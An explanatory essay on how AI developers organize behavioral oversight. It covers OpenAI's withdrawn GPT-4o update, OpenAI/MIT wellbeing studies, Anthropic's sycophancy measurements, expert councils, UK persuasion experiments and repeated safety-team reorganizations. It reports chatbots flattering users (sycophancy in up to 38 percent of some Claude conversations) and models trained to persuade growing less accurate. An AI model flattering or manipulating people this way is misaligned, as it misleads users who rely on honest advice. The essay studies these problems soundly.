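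None of this shows that anyone has used the new rule to stop a release. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down a model in August 2026, but because of its hacking abilities, not its personality. The rule may also work without the public seeing it, if developers fix a model before anyone has to block it. OpenAI has kept its promise to measure sycophancy, but outsiders can't yet tell whether a tester's objection would now outweigh good figures.

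### The OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI had already researched a closely related problem. On March 21, 2025, five weeks before the update, it published two studies with the MIT Media Lab on how ChatGPT affects people's emotional wellbeing.

One was a randomized trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person got one of three versions: text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Each also got one of three tasks: discussing a personal subject, such as what they were most grateful for; discussing an impersonal one, such as how history shaped technology; or discussing a subject of their choice. This made nine groups. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional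 dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

For the same amount of use, people who used either the engaging or the neutral voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The estimated differences in loneliness were 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the advantages of voice faded with longer use. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent on the chatbot. The engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral one, although many people had expected a more humanlike chatbot to create more attachment.

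The most widely repeated finding is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more. This finding is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, which ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

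The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and less sociable over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this. The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so the trial missed any change during that week.

The second study used data that only OpenAI had. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, requests for support or the use of pet names. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for three months and compared the results with 4,076 survey replies. The survey was limited because people chose whether to answer and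 it appeared only on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

Emotional conversations were rare, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. This is a problem for any test that relies on averages. If an update made 1 percent of users worse off by a full point on a five-point scale and didn't affect anyone else, the average would change by only 0.01. A trial of 981 people would include about ten of the affected users, whereas a company with millions of conversations can look for them directly.

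The research had little immediate effect on the product. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) mentions one related change, an update to the Model Spec, which is the company's public statement of how its models should behave. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not turned that principle or its research into a test that the update had to pass.

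### Anthropic's societal impacts team

Anthropic's societal impacts team studies how people use the company's Claude models. In 2024 it introduced Clio, a tool that uses AI models to summarize and group conversations so that researchers can see general patterns without reading individual exchanges.

Breaking results down by topic can show developers where a model most needs correcting, which an overall average would hide. Anthropic's 2026 study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

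The study measured what Claude said but not how it affected users. Someone might ignore the flattery, or might leave a marriage because of it. To measure these effects, researchers would have to follow users over time, as the trial at MIT did. Outsiders also see only the analyses that Anthropic chooses to publish. Publishing an analysis doesn't give the team a say over the next release.

### Clinicians as advisers

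Companies can also get behavioral expertise from people they don't employ. In October 2025 OpenAI formed a council of researchers and other experts on how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI.

OpenAI also worked with mental health professionals on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. The plan was to define the problem, begin to measure it, check the approach, reduce the risks, and then keep measuring. Georgetown Law (2025) said that OpenAI's announcement of this work left parents, policymakers and clinicians with unanswered questions. But the process gave clinicians a more specific role than offering general advice, because engineers could use their definition of a bad answer to measure how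 the model did and train it to avoid such answers.

In the month the council was formed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, every member objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The members expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get around the age checks. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages did make many errors.

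OpenAI kept the plan until March, when it shelved adult mode indefinitely after two delays and opposition from employees, investors and advisers, according to TNW's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The council may have influenced the decision, but the timing suggests that its advice was not enough. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, so it may have been cutting back on projects for other reasons. Even so, the council probably made the plan harder to defend, because investors and employees could point to a unanimous objection from experts the company had chosen itself.

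### Persuasion experiments in a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell a chatbot, worked with several universities on some of the largest experiments so far on whether AI can change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The experiments tested how far a model could move people's opinions, whether or not its claims were true, unlike debate experiments, which test whether AI arguments help people reach the right answer.

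The researchers found that a model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed it than on the two things many people had feared, larger models and arguments tailored to each person. Training models to choose the reply most likely to persuade increased their effect by as much as 51 percent, so a model that would otherwise have moved opinion by 10 points could move it by about 15. Instructions increased the effect by up to 27 percent, and telling the model to supply a lot of information worked especially well. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

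A company would have had a harder time publishing this study, which is partly a guide to making a chatbot more manipulative and shows that such a chatbot would be less truthful. The institute could do the training itself because it had access to Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British supercomputer. It could also compare people who had a persuasive conversation to a control group who did not, which the MIT trial could not do. But it studied paid participants who had agreed to discuss politics. Only the companies can see how often ordinary users ask a chatbot about an election and what the chatbot tells them.

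The subject has become more pressing since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. The British institute can warn the public and the government about such abilities, but it can't order a company to change a model.

Each arrangement so far has had some of the four powers and lacked others:

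| Group | Data on real use | Say before release | Freedom to publish | Protection from reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testers and model behavior staff | Yes | Advice, which managers overrode in April 2025 | The company decides | None |
| MIT Media Lab researchers | Mostly from their own trial | None | Yes, and they published the trial | Yes, as university staff |
| Anthropic's societal impacts team | Yes, through automated analysis | No announced veto | The company decides | None guaranteed |
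| OpenAI's expert council | What the company tells it | Advice only | Its objection to adult mode became public through the press | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | What companies choose to share | No legal power to block | Yes | From companies, but not from ministers |

### Reorganizations

Companies have often moved or closed such teams. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about this kind of work, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. The interviews took place before most companies had a chatbot with millions of users, so they are better evidence about the past than about companies today.

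Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff. The difficulties came from how the companies organized work:

- Managers had launch dates to meet, and they often consulted ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model. Staff said they had more success when a team consulted them early, as advocates of formative evaluation would expect.
- Companies rewarded employees for improving measures such as revenue or monthly users. Engineers who tried a tool for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80 percent or 85, and often there was no answer.
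- Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had already tried.

Another interviewee had learned to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offer to help make a better product. That probably won over some engineers, but it works only when the ethical choice also improves the product. The intern's team had to prove that a company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by making it less engaging, and the intern never saw evidence that strong. OpenAI's testers had a similar problem in 2025, when their impressions had to outweigh measurements that supported release.

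Objecting was also personally risky. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one who would have to expose a serious problem, with nothing to protect him. Several interviewees said people from marginalized groups faced more of this pressure.

Later events fit this picture. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, although it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its work on generative AI. OpenAI has reorganized most often:

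| Date | Team at OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI | It closed when its leader resigned |
| August 2025 | Model Behavior, about 14 researchers who shaped how models interact with people | It joined Post Training, a larger research group |
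| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months |
| July 2026 | The safety teams | They began reporting to a vice president in charge of both research and safety |
| July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |

Most of these teams did technical or policy work. Only Model Behavior focused mainly on how the model behaves toward its users, and it stopped being a separate team four months after the GPT-4o update showed why that work mattered. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* describes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who wanted the team's work closer to model development. Jang, the team's founding leader, moved to a new project.

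Chen gave a similar reason for the merger of July 2026, writing that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the head of ethics left after less than a year. Sandhini Agarwal, a co-author of both wellbeing studies, had left in July. Departures like these can harm a company more than a changed organization chart does, because the people who leave know why earlier colleagues made a rule and what happened when someone ignored it.

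The dispute over Preparedness is partly about wording. OpenAI says the team still exists and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the interim head of safety. The Financial Times had reported much the same division of responsibilities but described it as the end of the team.

### Separate teams or dispersed staff

One criticism of these arrangements is that engineers can easily ignore a separate team. According to TNW, warnings sent to a central office may end up in a file because different people write the assessments and build the models. The opposite criticism is that staff who work inside a development group lose their independence, because their manager is responsible for getting the model finished and may also decide whether they get promoted.

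OpenAI's experience in 2025 provides an example for each side. The research on emotional reliance was separate from the release process, and the company published it without using it to test the April update. The expert testers worked directly with the new model and raised their concern before the release, but managers went ahead anyway. Having the wellbeing researchers work more closely with the engineers might have produced a test for sycophancy, but it would not have given the testers' impressions more weight in the release decision.

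Placing behavioral researchers within engineering teams therefore seems better for improving a design, while keeping them in a separate group seems better for stopping a release. A researcher who sits with the training team can notice that a new reward signal favors flattery in time to change its weight. But that researcher would find it hard to tell their own manager to miss a launch date. Someone outside the team can say that more easily, but only if a rule requires the manager to listen.

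The slowdown of August 2026 is a partial exception. Responsibility for catastrophic risks at OpenAI was by then spread over several teams, but the company still held back a model. Its written framework defined which hacking abilities count as critical, so nobody had to argue from a vague impression. A clear threshold may survive a reorganization better than a team does. But OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, and a threshold for a model whose behavior seems slightly off would be much harder to write.

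### An open letter from behavioral scientists

Nine researchers, including the health psychologist Susan Michie and the statistician Susan Murphy, published the open letter *The missing discipline in AI* in the journal Wellcome Open Research (Sacher, Michie and colleagues, 2026; revised June 15). It argues that AI systems can harm people even when their answers are accurate, for example by making them less confident in their own judgment or less likely to see a doctor. Companies usually measure accuracy, efficiency and user satisfaction, none of which would reveal these harms.

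Their main proposal is a series of behavioral tests during development. Before release, developers would run a system through structured scenarios to find out how it might mislead or harm users. They could use simulated users to explore possible problems, but would also study real people if the system could affect them significantly. If people will use the system repeatedly, researchers would follow them over time. Behavioral scientists would help write the prompts, plan the training and design the tests, instead of reviewing a finished product. The amount of testing would depend on the risk.

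Sacher and colleagues make four other recommendations that support this one. They want organizations to include behavioral scientists from design through governance, funders to set aside money for behavioral testing, researchers to develop common measures of effects such as trust and reliance, and institutions to train people from different fields together. Common measures would give engineers a target score when they ask for one, which could help with the difficulty that Ali and colleagues' interviewees described. Sacher and colleagues admit that their central term, "psychological competence", is not yet a validated measure.

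Several of the recommendations describe things OpenAI had already tried. It had run a four-week trial with nearly a thousand people, built classifiers for emotional reliance, and had experienced testers try the model before release. But in April 2025, it had no connection between this work and the decision to launch. Sacher and colleagues ask for "clear accountability", but don't say who should be accountable, what result should stop a release, or who could overrule a company that went ahead. Their letter also isn't legally binding, unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

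Funders have the most leverage of the groups addressed. A research council or charity could refuse to pay for a health chatbot unless the applicants budget for behavioral testing, and universities would have to comply. That could improve many smaller systems, but the companies with the most users don't depend on research grants.
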